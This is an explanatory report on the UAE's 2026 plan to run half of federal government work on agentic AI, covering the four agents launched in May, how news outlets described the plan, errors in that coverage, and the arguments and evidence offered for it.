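# How media and analysts reacted to the UAE's government AI agents in 2026

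## What the UAE announced in April and launched in May 2026

On 23 April 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced that half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations would run on agentic AI within two years. Agentic AI is artificial intelligence that plans and carries out a series of steps towards a goal with limited supervision, instead of only answering questions. An AI agent is one such system set to a particular job. On 20 May the government released its first four agents, for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support, and described each in one sentence. News outlets and analysts in the Gulf and abroad responded to both events but did not always distinguish clearly between them, although the April target covers every ministry and the May launch consisted of four office tools.

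### A permit application, with and without an agent

Suppose a small trader needs a permit to import food. Today she has to find the right service, learn which authority runs it, work out the requirements, submit her documents and follow the application to the end. Mohammed bin Tuleiah, the official who leads the public-services side of the project, described the current system in roughly these terms in August 2026, according to Al Bayan's *"الوطنية للذكاء الاصطناعي المساعد" تطلق دليلاً موحداً لتصميم خدمات حكومية* (2026), an Arabic report on a new design guide for federal bodies. In the system he wants, the trader would only have to say what she needs. The agent would work out what she means, collect any documents that government bodies already hold, plan the steps, ask for her consent before acting, file the application through the government's own systems and follow it from one authority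 to the next. It would also handle the payment and report the outcome. If the case was unusual or a system failed, the agent would pass it to an official with a record of every step so far, so she wouldn't have to explain herself again. She could also query the result, correct it or object to it.

A chatbot would only tell an applicant which form to use, and older automation would move the form along a fixed route. Ibrahim (2026) made a similar distinction in *UAE's agentic AI push could turn government into engine of economic speed*, writing that the new systems are supposed to trigger actions and coordinate tasks across public services. To do that, they must identify the applicant, and the UAE's existing national identity verification system, UAE Pass, could make this possible.

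The example leaves open who grants the permit. Filling in an application and following it up is clerical work, whereas approving or refusing it is an exercise of public power, and people use the word "agentic" for systems that do either. Official descriptions differ on how independently such systems act. An English account of a tax authority meeting, maktoum.ae's *Maktoum bin Mohammed chairs FTA Board of Directors meeting* (2026), defines agentic AI as "self-executing and self-leading". The national committee that issued the August guide has an Arabic name in which the corresponding word means something closer to "assistive". In May, Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister who runs the project, compared agentic AI to "an additional team member who executes the tasks you assign", as Aletihad's *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government in Agentic AI* (2026) reported,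 and that description does not obviously fit a "self-leading" system.

### The federal government and the emirates

The April target applies to the federal government, meaning the national ministries and bodies such as the Federal Tax Authority. Each of the seven emirates also has its own ruler and government, and residents of Abu Dhabi and Dubai deal with both levels.

Individual emirates also have AI programmes, which are easy to mistake for the federal one. Abu Dhabi's government intends to become "fully AI-native" by 2027, a goal that the Abu Dhabi Department of Government Enablement (2025) repeated at a technology fair in October 2025. Its main showpiece is TAMM, the emirate's app for public services. At the same fair, the department unveiled AutoGov, a TAMM function that handles recurring tasks for users, such as renewing licences, paying utility bills and booking routine medical appointments.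 AutoGov is closer to the trader's permit than anything the federal government released in May, but it is an Abu Dhabi service, not a federal one.

Dubai has at least two schemes of its own. One will assess hundreds of possible uses of agentic AI across 33 of the emirate's government bodies, according to The National's *Dubai launches agentic AI accelerator to transform public-facing government services* (2026). The other concerns private companies and also has a two-year deadline, according to Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed launches new initiative to transition Dubai's private sector*. The Dubai and federal schemes are easy to confuse, partly because Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum is both prime minister of the federation and ruler of Dubai, and Dubai's press office publishes federal Cabinet statements alongside news of the emirate.

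### 23 April: the framework and its wording

Sheikh Mohammed announced the framework after a Cabinet meeting, under directives from the president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan. In the Cabinet statement, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, he spoke of moving half of government sectors and services to agentic AI "for autonomous execution and decision-making", and said that AI models can already run a series of actions "without human intervention". He was blunter in his post on X, where he wrote that AI is no longer a tool and that it "analyses, decides, executes, and improves in real time". Khaleej Times' *Sheikh Mohammed announces 50% of UAE govt services to run on AI* (2026) carried the post the same afternoon.

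Taken alone, those phrases describe a government in which software makes the decisions. But the Cabinet statement also uses a much milder phrase for AI, "executive partner to support decisions", and in the post the partner's role is to "accelerate" decisions. Critics can therefore quote "decides" as accurately as supporters can quote "support". Neither text specifies which decisions an agent might make alone and which would stay with an official.

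According to the Cabinet statement, the government will assess ministers, directors general and whole entities over the two years on their ability to adopt the change, their speed in putting the new standards into practice, their grasp of the technology and their mastery of AI tools. The post lists only "speed of adoption, quality of implementation, and mastery of AI in redesigning government work". Speed is therefore one criterion among several, though the post lists it first. The post also includes quality but doesn't define it.

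Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a vice president and deputy prime minister who also chairs the Presidential Court, oversees the project. Al Gergawi, the minister of Cabinet affairs, chairs the task force that carries it out. Each ministry and federal body was to form its own team, reporting directly to him, according to Inc. Arabia's *The UAE Aims To Become World's First Government To Run Half Its* (2026).

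The same Cabinet meeting approved data policies that matter to the plan. One makes digital records the official source of core government data. Another, on data sharing, is based on collecting information once and using it across federal bodies, local bodies and the private sector. The agent in the permit example can spare the trader her paperwork only if this kind of sharing works, because it has to find documents she gave to a different authority years earlier.

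It is less clear what "half" refers to. Sheikh Mohammed spoke of "sectors and services", and the project description adds "operations", but these cannot be counted together. For scale, federal entities had 1,633 digital services in 2025 and completed more than 308 million digital transactions, according to figures the Cabinet reviewed in September 2026, published in Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*.

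### Four weeks of preparation

At a meeting on 30 April, the finance minister, Sheikh Maktoum bin Mohammed, who chairs the Federal Tax Authority's board, told the authority to begin preparing for the target. The account of the meeting on maktoum.ae does not mention an audit agent, although the government launched one 20 days later.

On 12 May Al Gergawi briefed Sheikh Mohammed on progress. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI*, Al Gergawi's team was then identifying "the requirements and mechanisms needed" for the shift. The government had therefore set the target and its deadline before working out what they would require. The ambition had not shrunk, since the same account describes models capable of "making decisions independently".

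Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* reports that the Cabinet met again on 18 May and approved three things. The first was a list of services for phase one. The public version lists only four categories (services for citizens, residents, businesses, and the general public) and no individual services, so an outsider could not tell whether the trader's permit was included.

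The second was a training programme for 80,000 federal employees, the entire federal workforce by Al Gergawi's figure. It sorts them into five groups: leaders, technical staff, specialists, the general workforce, and people who will train others. National universities and international technology companies help to run it, and a digital platform built on agentic AI is to give each employee training suited to their role and level. Two days later, Al Gergawi said the government would tie training directly to promotions, appointments and performance reviews. He also wanted the 80,000 to reach the productive capacity of 800,000. Aletihad's report of the speech doesn't explain how he arrived at that number, which reads more like a slogan than a forecast. By late November, nine technology companies had signed up as training partners, according to *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate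 government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* (Ata, 2026).

Third, the Cabinet put the minister or head of each federal body in charge of its team. The teams set targets and choose the indicators that will measure the change. This is awkward because the government also assesses those ministers on how well and how fast they adopt agentic AI. Al Gergawi's task force may correct for this, but the May framework, as published, sets no common standard.

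### 20 May: the retreat

More than 400 ministers, federal leaders and media officials met on 20 May at Qasr Al Watan, the presidential palace in Abu Dhabi. Al Gergawi opened the meeting with a plan in five tracks: training, technology and data, internal operations, strategy and governance, and public services. The plan has no track for "sectors", but the operations track has a 50% target covering human resources, finance, procurement and internal audit, and the services track has its own 50% target. This suggests that "half" means half of operations and, separately, half of services.

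The governance track has the boldest targets, a tenfold increase in the speed of complex decisions and a "100 per cent improvement" in their accuracy and quality. Aletihad reports no baseline for either, and without one it is unclear what doubling accuracy would mean.

Al Gergawi said his ministry already ran around 140 agentic assistants on a platform called GovAI. Sultan Al Jaber, the industry minister and chief executive of the state oil company ADNOC, told the audience that ADNOC used more than 115 agents in functions such as finance, procurement and auditing. The four tools the government launched that day were therefore the first official federal cohort, though federal staff had used such software before.

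### The four agents

Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* is the official launch statement and the source of nearly everything the press reported about the four agents in May.

The procurement agent "supports" the teams that buy goods and services for the state. It streamlines sourcing, the work of finding and comparing suppliers, so that purchases go through faster. It is not clear from the description whether the agent ranks bidders, recommends a winner or only prepares paperwork, and the difference matters to any company that bids.

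The government hopes the tax auditing agent will improve data checks and reviews of tax files, and so raise compliance, shorten audits and improve their results. The statement does not name the users, but they are presumably auditors at the Federal Tax Authority, which that spring had 743,000 businesses registered for corporate tax and 587,000 registrants for value added tax. Of the four tools, this one comes closest to a decision that could hurt somebody. The official description would fit an agent that only flags mismatches for an auditor, but also a more consequential one that picks which companies to audit or proposes penalties.

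The UAE government calls customer service "customer happiness". Its customer happiness agent gives human service staff quick access to information so that they can answer people sooner. The public does not use it directly. Mira, a concierge agent for people seeking government services, followed in November, according to TradeArabia's *UAE launches AI assistant 'Mira' for government services* (2026). As described, the May tool could consist of a good search engine and a language model, and it might never need to plan a series of steps.

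Only the technical support agent is described as "managing" anything. To keep digital services available, it manages IT services and helps technical teams when systems have problems. "Managing" could mean restarting a failed server without asking anyone, or just sorting requests into the right queue.

Three of the four descriptions are about helping staff or speeding up a review, and the fourth gives an agent something to manage inside the government's own computer systems. None describes an agent granting a permit, awarding a contract or issuing a tax bill. These tasks fall short of the April wording, "decides, executes", so criticism of that wording does not automatically apply to the May tools. Some coverage treated the two as the same. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Rolls Out 4 AI Agents to Speed Procurement, Audits, and Support* said that "these AI agents are set to convert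 50% of all government services and operations". Four tools for back offices and service desks could not do that. The conversion depends on many more agents, which federal bodies are to build on FedAI, a shared platform that the government did not unveil until November.

The launch statement names no supplier or underlying AI model for any of the four agents, and it contains no test results or error rates. It also does not specify which records each agent can open, which actions it can take, or whether an employee has to approve its output before it takes effect. The National explained what an AI agent is and described each of the four, but it had none of these details either. The government may well have tested all four thoroughly before the launch, but anyone who praised or criticised them in May was relying on four sentences about their purpose.

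## "AI-run government": how news outlets described the plan

On 3 May 2026 Fox News published a column about the UAE under a headline announcing a plan for an "AI-run government". The column itself is more cautious than the headline and does not use the phrase "AI-run". It covers only the two-year target that the Cabinet set on 23 April, because the government did not release its four agents until 20 May. Its author, Kurt Knutsson, writes about consumer technology as "CyberGuy". The American radio station WFMD carried the same text.

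### The Fox News column

Knutsson writes that most governments are still debating whether to use AI, whereas this plan "puts speed and execution front and center". He expects agentic systems to carry out some government tasks from start to finish, with examples including faster permit approvals, automated public services and systems that respond at once to changes in demand.

He treats the plan as a bet. If it works, other governments may copy it, and people elsewhere will ask why their own services are slower. If it goes badly, it will expose the risks of moving this fast with official decisions, personal data and public trust. He also thinks that training every federal employee could become a model for other countries or show how hard it is to retrain a workforce at that scale. He expects similar experiments in the United States to come mainly from states and cities.

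Knutsson worries about accountability, privacy, bias and trust. When an AI system makes a bad decision, it can be hard to establish whether the system, its developer or the agency using it is at fault. Governments might collect and store more personal data. Flawed data could skew approvals or enforcement in ways that are hard to spot, and people may not accept a machine's decision even if the machine works as intended. Knutsson attributes the accountability concern to unnamed "critics" and the privacy concern to unnamed "some experts", and says "supporters", also unnamed, reply that strong oversight and transparency can manage the risks.

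These worries are reasonable, but they would apply to almost any government that adopted AI, and a reader can't tell whether the critics had looked at the UAE's plan. The column also misses how privacy could be affected by the collect-once policy on data sharing, which the Cabinet approved alongside the target. The policy might reduce the amount of data the state collects, which is part of what Knutsson worries about, but still increase the number of organisations that can see it.

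Knutsson also overstates how far the project had got. He writes that the UAE has "a detailed plan in place", and he is struck by how quickly it is moving from concept to execution. By 3 May, the government had published mainly a deadline, a chain of command, a promise of training and some criteria for judging ministries. Nine days later, Al Gergawi's team was still identifying the project's requirements.

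There is no agreed way to settle the bet, because Knutsson never defines what it would mean for the plan to "work". The official target doesn't resolve this, since it measures how much of government adopts agentic AI. If half of federal services used agents by April 2028, the government would meet its target, but the bet would still be unsettled if some traders got import permits sooner while more were wrongly refused.

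Punjab Kesari's *UAE Targets AI-Run Government in 2 Years* (2026), published in India on 4 May, soon after Knutsson's Fox column, follows that column almost point by point. It lists the same four worries in the same order and includes the same remark that the timetable leaves "little room for error", but mentions neither Fox nor Knutsson. Like the column, it doesn't name the critics, so a reader who saw both could easily mistake one columnist's summary for two independent reports of criticism.

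### "Run on" and "run by"

Business Today used the phrase before Fox, with a question mark, in *World's first AI-run government?* (2026), published on the night of 23 April. The verb "run" came from the UAE government. Sheikh Mohammed wrote in his English post on X that half of government sectors, services and operations "will run on Agentic AI". Marginal Revolution's *From the UAE* reproduces the whole post. The economist Tyler Cowen, who co-writes the blog, added that he did not think it was only public relations.

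A government "run on" AI uses it to operate, while one "run by" AI is under its control. Khaleej Times kept the official "on" in its headline on the afternoon of the announcement, as did MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East in *UAE Plans to Run 50% of Government on Agentic AI*. The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* and Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* used "power", which has much the same meaning as "run on".

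Other headlines put the software in charge. The change is clearest in The Decoder's *The UAE wants half its government run by autonomous AI agents*, whose article goes back to "run on" in its second sentence. Digital Watch used a stronger verb in *Agentic AI to take over half of UAE public sector*. The most distorted headline, *UAE Head Announces Handing Over The Country's Governance To AI* (2026), came from the Belarusian news site Charter 97 a day after the announcement, but its article gives the usual target of up to half of services and operations within two years.

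Fewer headlines used "decide" than "run", although "decide" was the bolder word in the official post. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East used it in the line below its headline, which said agentic systems will "analyze, decide, and execute across ministries".

Writers who changed "run on AI" to "run by AI" had some excuse, because the government had described its software in similar terms. Sheikh Mohammed had written that AI "decides", and the Cabinet statement promised autonomous decision-making. Emirates247's *50% of government services to run on AI in 2 years* (2026) carries a longer version of his post, apparently translated from Arabic, in which he describes "self-executing" models. The phrase "AI-run" also correctly conveys that the plan goes well beyond giving officials a chatbot.

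The main problem with the phrase "AI-run government" is that it overstates the plan's scope. The target covers only half of the federal government's work, which Knutsson and Business Today both mention in their opening paragraphs. The phrase also suggests that software would replace the people at the top, but the plan kept ministers in place and made them accountable for adopting AI.

Officials later used milder language. ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) reports that more than 100 of them attended an August workshop guided by the principle "human leads, AI enables". The UAE Government's web page, *Agentic AI for Government Services*, describes assistants that carry out "authorised actions", with human support when needed. Headline writers in April could not have known about these descriptions, which would not have settled whether "AI-run"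 was accurate anyway, because an official can authorise an agent to refuse permits as well as to file applications for them.

"AI-run" is therefore a fair, if loose, paraphrase of the ambition that Sheikh Mohammed announced, but it is wrong as a description of the federal government in 2026. On the day Fox used the term, the government had not yet launched its first official cohort of agents, and the four agents that followed were office tools. At the end of November, *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) still used "run" for what remained a plan.

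### Calmer verbs for the May launch

Most outlets used weaker verbs for the four agents than for the April plan. The evidence is clearest in outlets that covered both, because differences in house style matter less there. In April, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East wrote that the UAE planned to "run" half of government on AI, while its May headline described four agents that would "speed" procurement, audits and support. The National first described services "powered by" AI, then on launch day wrote that the agents would "aid" tax audits and customer service (The National, 2026), a verb that fits the official description of the tax agent well.

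Emirates247 also softened its language. It wrote in an April headline that services would "run on AI", but *UAE launches AI assistants for government services, says Mohammed bin Rashid* (2026) describes assistants that "support" various areas of work. The change may be due more to translation than to editorial caution. The article turns "customer happiness" into "dealer happiness", which looks like an over-literal translation from Arabic, and the word "assistants" could also come from the translation.

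Khaleej Times, by contrast, dropped "on" altogether in its May headline, *UAE rolls out 4 AI agents to run public services*, which is preserved on GCC AI Research, a site that collects Gulf AI news. This is a bigger mistake than Fox's, because Khaleej Times was describing particular tools rather than an ambition, as Fox was. Nobody requests a tax audit as a service, and the customer happiness agent only helps staff. The word "automate" causes a similar problem in Fast Company Middle East's *UAE launches AI agents across government to automate public services*.

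Even The National, a careful outlet, changed its verb from "aid" to "manage" in nine days. Its later feature (2026) reported that officials had "unleashed AI agents to manage tax auditing, technical support and procurement". The official statement had used "manage" only for IT services. A company facing an audit would want to know whether the software helps the auditor check a file or manages the audit, and The National gave no new information about the tool to justify the change.

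### Errors in the coverage

Some outlets attributed the plan to Dubai instead of the UAE. An OECD database lists a report by the cryptocurrency news site BeInCrypto as "Dubai Will be Run By AI Agents, Says UAE Government", which seems to have been its original headline. The current headline, *UAE Orders 50% of Government Operations to Run on Agentic AI*, names the UAE. News Anarchist (2026) also credited Dubai with "a big step into the future", one sentence before giving the target for the UAE. Both mistakes probably arose because the UAE's prime minister is also the ruler of Dubai.

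Coverage of Abu Dhabi caused a subtler confusion in July. Axios' *UAE's big bet on AI* (2026) uses the same image of a bet as Knutsson and names the whole country in its title, but it describes TAMM, the Abu Dhabi emirate's app. Stanciuc's *Abu Dhabi's AI-native government runs daily life* (2026) names the emirate correctly, but a heading on the page states that Abu Dhabi "already runs its government on AI". A reader who remembered "AI-run government" from May might have concluded that the federal plan was nearly two years ahead of schedule.

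Some outlets also misstated the deadline. The target set on 23 April 2026 is due in April 2028, the year given in BeInCrypto's current headline. ANI's report on the August workshop correctly gives two years, but the title of its web page on the Indian site NewKerala reads "50% Government Ops by 2026", which would have left less than five months. GCC AI Research's *Agentic AI to run 50% of UAE govt services*, a summary of a Khaleej Times article, says "within the next year". The summary probably introduced that error, since Hetarth's post under the same headline gives two years. On Charter 97, the line under the headline reads "For two years", which suggests a temporary arrangement rather than a deadline.

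Another problem with the deadline is that officials and news outlets kept repeating "within two years" without saying that the period began in April 2026. In October the Arabic daily Emarat Al Youm (2026) reported the AI minister, Omar Al Olama, as saying that agents would deliver half of federal services over "the coming two years". Taken literally, that moves the deadline from April to October 2028. Gokulan's *UAE's next AI leap*, a Gulf News report from 27 November, still has "within two years" in its headline. Neither report announces an extension, so this is more likely a stock phrase than a quiet postponement. It will still make the target harder to check, because by 2028 supporters and critics could each cite a published date that suits them.

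The most common slip was to shorten "sectors, services and operations" to "services". Khaleej Times and Emirates247 did so in their headlines but gave all three nouns further down, while The National used "services" in both its headline and its opening sentence. Official sources also shortened the phrase. The Dubai Media Office used only "sectors" in its 23 April headline, and by the Cabinet meeting of 18 May the official wording was "services and operations". ANI's August report has "operations, services, and tasks".

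The choice between "services" and "operations" changes what would count as success. Half of "services" would be about 800 of the digital services that federal entities had in 2025, which an outsider could try to count. "Operations" include internal work that the public never sees and that nobody has listed. The National called the May launch a significant step towards delivering half of all government services through agentic AI, but procurement and IT support are operations, and the public does not use any of the four tools directly. The launch was therefore a small start on the full target, which includes operations, and hardly a start on the services-only version.

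### The "AI hazard" label

The plan also appears in a monitor of AI incidents kept by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries. The entry, *UAE Plans Massive Government Automation with Agentic AI*, classes the plan as an "AI hazard". The classification and its explanation are both marked as AI-generated, and a notice on the page says the information should not be reported as the official view of the OECD or its members.

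The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains how such labels arise. A news database processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model removes events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles, and if these classifications differ from the event's label, the event takes the most common one. Another model writes the title and summary from three of the articles. The OECD does not independently verify the news reports.

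An "incident" requires actual harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of human rights, while a "hazard" is an event that "could plausibly lead to" such harm. The UAE's plan to hand government work to autonomous software easily meets the definition of a hazard. According to the entry, the plan could lead to mismanagement, rights violations and operational disruption, but none of these has occurred.

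The label is reasonable by the monitor's own definition, but it adds little to the news reports behind it. One of the five items listed under the entry is Cowen's blog post, which consists of Sheikh Mohammed's announcement and a sentence of comment. The model classed that post as a hazard too, based on the planned scale and autonomy of the systems, so the classification in effect relies on the prime minister's own claims about autonomous government. All five items date from 23 April, so the label applies to the target and not to the tools that the government launched four weeks later.

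## The case in favour: faster services and changed jobs

The most detailed case for the plan appeared in two Abu Dhabi newspapers in late May. The National's editorial *The UAE is on a journey* (2026) went online early on 20 May, before the government launched its four agents, so it responds to the April target and the training programme approved on 18 May. On 24 May Aletihad published Ibrahim's round-up of expert opinion, and on 29 May The National published a feature. Both came out after the launch, but the experts in them mostly describe services that the four agents do not provide. Several of those experts work for companies that sell AI systems or advice on using them.

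The National mainly argues in its editorial that the UAE will turn agentic AI from a specialists' tool into a "core capability" by introducing it throughout the government instead of in one or two departments. Introducing it widely also has a practical benefit that The National doesn't mention. If an import permit needs approval from four authorities and only one has an agent, the file still waits in three queues. A trial in a single department could therefore make the technology look less useful than it is. A target of one half has a similar problem, because a permit that depends on both converted and unconverted offices will still move at the speed of the slower ones.

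### A concierge for every resident

Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, told The National that governments should do more than put AI into jobs that people do now. He would ask whether each citizen could have a "personal AI concierge" with access to all the government's websites. In his example, someone who needs to renew her driving licence and change healthcare programme tells the concierge both things at once, and it deals with the authorities for her.

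Varghese, an editor at Gulf News, illustrates the steps in between with a visa renewal in *Agentic AI is coming to UAE government services*. The system checks that the resident is eligible, retrieves her existing records, points out missing documents, submits the application, pays the fee and sends her updates. Varghese adds that all the steps remain, but the resident no longer sees them. This saves her time. Whether the government also saves time depends on whether it has cut unnecessary steps, since an agent can quickly fill in forms that serve no purpose.

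Varghese also suggests that visa renewals could go from days to minutes. That is realistic only if software approves the renewals as well, because a concierge can file an application quickly but the resident must still wait if an official has to approve it. Having software approve renewals is a much bigger step than having it help people apply.

Daley thought such a concierge could exist within a decade or sooner. On 23 November, the UAE unveiled Mira, a federal assistant that closely resembles his idea. Mira will launch in March 2027 with residency, identity documents, passport renewals, education and healthcare, and the government wants all its services on it by the end of that year, according to Saseendran (2026), in *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027*. People will be able to use it in their own languages.

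Sheikh Mohammed said that Mira would carry out transactions as well as answer questions. In his examples, which Al Bayan published, a parent asks how a child is doing at a state school, a patient keeps track of appointments and talks to a doctor by phone, an investor renews contracts, a pensioner asks about a pension, and a citizen renews a passport or identity card. The parent and the pensioner only want information, while the investor and the citizen want transactions that renew something they already have. None of the examples involves applying for a first licence or contesting a refusal, where a mistake by the agent could do the most harm.

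Two days later the Cabinet told all federal entities to connect their services to Mira by set dates, according to Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). Daley's version, read literally, would use the government's existing websites much as a person does, and could fail whenever an authority redesigned a page. Connecting each authority's systems directly should be more reliable, but every authority has to do the work. The instruction to connect is therefore better evidence that the government is serious than the name or the examples, although the public can't yet use Mira and nobody outside the government can say how well it works.

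### "Invisible government" and AutoGov

Xavier Fresquet, who heads the AI centre at Sorbonne University Abu Dhabi, described to The National a system that might act before a resident asks, unlike the one in Daley's example. It would have information about a person's circumstances, such as a change of job or a family event, and coordinate the departments concerned. Suppose a resident changes jobs and her new employer reports this to one authority. An agent could work out that her visa and identity card need updating too. It could then prepare both changes from existing records and ask her to confirm them, and she might never learn that they required separate forms.

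Fresquet calls the goal "an invisible government that amplifies human autonomy". He has a good point about paperwork, since few people want to fill in the same form twice, but he is less convincing where people might want a say. If the agent misunderstands a family event and changes the wrong record, a person who never saw the steps may not find out until something else goes wrong.

A completely invisible government would also conflict with a standard set by one of the plan's own ministers. Ohood Al Roumi, the minister of state for government development, wrote in a January newspaper essay, *The UAE shows the difference between a government that uses AI* (Al Roumi, 2026), that citizens "must know when and how AI is used". The essay predates the target by almost three months. A short notice and a request for confirmation would largely solve the problem, though they would make services slightly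 less convenient.

AutoGov, the TAMM function for recurring tasks, is the nearest thing to invisible government already in use. Axios reported that it handles the paperwork and pays what people owe "without being asked". The Abu Dhabi Department of Government Enablement says users can set preferences and customise the automation, so they presumably give permission once and AutoGov acts on it repeatedly. That is reasonable for an electricity bill, but someone who wanted to dispute a charge would have to stop the payment in time.

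AutoGov supports part of the federal case. TAMM brings together more than 1,100 services from over 90 public and private partners, so a government in the UAE has already worked out how to combine many organisations' services in one app. Axios also found that nearly everyone in Abu Dhabi had adopted TAMM. But neither source gives how many people use AutoGov or how many times it has paid the wrong amount. Renewals are also about the easiest service to automate, because the holder has already qualified once and the authority knows the expiry date. An agent that handles them well might still do badly with first applications.

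TAMM's director general, Mohamed Al Askar, told Aletihad's Ghaith that the app as a whole eliminates 34 million visits to service centres and saves 5.5 million government working hours a year. The two figures are consistent with each other, at about ten minutes of staff time for each avoided visit. But Al Askar gave them when Abu Dhabi unveiled AutoGov, so they can't include any savings from it. They describe what TAMM had achieved before, probably in large part by letting people do things online instead of at a counter. The federal government already has 1,633 digital services and has presumably made many of the same savings. It needs to know how much agents add to a service that is already online, which Al Askar's figures don't measure.

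### Missing documents and rule-based services

Amr Kamel, the chief executive of Microsoft UAE, suggested a more modest use to The National, software that identifies missing documents in a permit application before the applicant submits it. The authority would first have to turn its requirements into a checklist. The software would then identify each uploaded file, check it against the list and flag anything missing or out of date.

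This check could save a lot of time with little risk. A trader who forgets a certificate can correct the mistake the same afternoon, whereas now she may wait a week for an official to open her file and another week after she sends the certificate. If the software wrongly accepts a document, the official who reviews the application can still catch the error. But the trader needs a way to submit documents that the software wrongly rejects, or a faulty check could keep her from applying at all. Kamel's second example, routing a health inquiry to the right department without making the caller explain the problem several times, is similarly useful, though sending a sick person to the wrong place is a more serious mistake.

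Jad Haddad, a partner at the consultancy Oliver Wyman, told Ibrahim that the biggest gains would probably come in services that are "document-heavy, rules-based and spread across multiple government entities", and that many people use. Language models are good at reading documents, and officials can check the results against written rules. When several authorities share a case, much of the delay comes from passing it between them, and an agent can pass it on immediately. When many people use a service, even a small saving per case adds up, but one badly coded rule could affect thousands of people before anyone notices.

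Ibrahim's article lists immigration, licensing, permits, procurement and healthcare administration as early candidates. In healthcare, the experts expect agents to process claims and help patients find the right service before they have any part in clinical decisions. Only procurement overlaps with the four agents launched in May. Tax auditing involves many documents and rules, but an auditor also has to judge whether an odd-looking account reflects a mistake, fraud or just an unusual business. The government therefore did not start where Haddad would expect the public to gain most, although starting with tools for staff may have been safer.

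Another of Ibrahim's experts, the AI and data specialist Vasudha Khandeparkar, would let agents check eligibility and "trigger approvals" as well as validate documents. Whether that is clerical work depends on how much discretion the rule requires. The same checklist may require an applicant to be over 21, which takes no discretion to check, and to be of good character, which takes a great deal.

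### Why investors might care about predictable permits

Ibrahim points out that delays in permits, licences and renewals are hidden costs for companies, and Haddad argues that "more predictable" services would be an economic advantage. An investor may value predictability more than speed.

An unpredictable wait for a licence can cost a business more than a predictable wait with the same average length. A restaurant owner, for example, might pay 1,000 dirhams a day in rent. One authority always takes 20 days to issue her licence, so she can start her lease on day 20 and open that morning. Another takes 5 days half the time and 35 days the other half. Its average is also 20 days, but she doesn't know when to start the lease. If she starts it on day 5 and the licence takes 35 days, she pays 30,000 dirhams for an empty restaurant. If she waits until day 35 and the licence arrives on day 5, she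 loses a month of trade. A foreign company choosing between countries faces the same problem on a larger scale, with staff to hire and loans to repay.

Agents could remove the causes of the longest ordinary delays, such as a missing document that nobody mentions for a week or a file that sits with the wrong department. Hetarth Patel of the marketing software company WebEngage suggested to Ibrahim that starting a business could automatically trigger the licensing, compliance checks, banking paperwork and visa steps. If these ran at the same time, the total wait would depend on the slowest one rather than the sum of all of them.

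Agents could also make matters worse for some investors. If they clear simple applications in minutes and pass hard ones to officials, average times will fall, but a company with an unusual project could wait as long as before. It might wait longer if the authority had moved its experienced staff elsewhere. Even an applicant who gets a quick answer needs to know that the same facts would produce the same answer next month, which is harder to guarantee if the authority keeps changing its AI model. Ibrahim's experts give no figures for UAE permit times, so their economic argument is plausible but untested.

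Abhay Pandey, the founder of MAST Consulting Group, makes a different economic case in the same article. He thinks the target itself shows investors "long-term political support" for innovation, and that government adoption will create work for start-ups, cybersecurity firms and companies that integrate computer systems. He could be right even if permits get no faster, because the government would be a large customer. The benefits he describes would go more to technology companies than to the restaurant owner.

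### Two million decisions a day

Presight, an Abu Dhabi AI company, says it processes two million decisions a day within the UAE government. The National reported the figure alongside comments from Presight's chief executive, Thomas Pramotedham, who said the authorities already use the technology heavily.

It is unclear what Presight counts as a decision. Federal entities completed just over 308 million digital transactions in 2025, or about 845,000 a day. Presight's figure is more than twice that, so it can't be a count of completed federal services. It probably includes both work for the emirates and much smaller steps, such as reading the expiry date on a passport. Pramotedham mentions document processing, in which a single application could easily involve a dozen small decisions. He also mentions coordinating patients and choosing ambulance routes, and says that such systems are already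 operating "across Abu Dhabi".

If the figure is roughly right, UAE authorities have a lot of experience with automated processing that federal bodies could draw on. But the figure is weak evidence about agents, because Pramotedham distinguishes an "operational layer" of rule-based tasks from the more complex work he calls agentic, and the two million is not broken down between them. It also comes without an error rate. At that volume, even a system that was right 99.9% of the time would make 2,000 mistakes a day, and their seriousness would depend on whether they affected the spelling of a street name or the route of an ambulance. Presight also has a commercial interest in the programme, and Ata reported that in November it became one of the companies training federal staff.

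### Can agents do any task at a computer?

Daley's boldest forecast, made to The National, was that "within a year or two" an AI agent would be able to do any task that a person can do with a keyboard and a mouse. Counting from the end of May 2026, that means by mid-2028 at the latest, shortly after the federal target falls due. If he is right, limits on what AI models can do won't prevent the government from meeting the target.

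Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has run one of the most relevant tests. It gave AI models tasks that its employees do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to people. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. In October the two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, according to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They regard that as failure, since a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work the two models produced if an employee had submitted it.

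Newer models still fell short of the employee standard in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met it. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, so even a top-ranked model may not produce work that an employer would accept.

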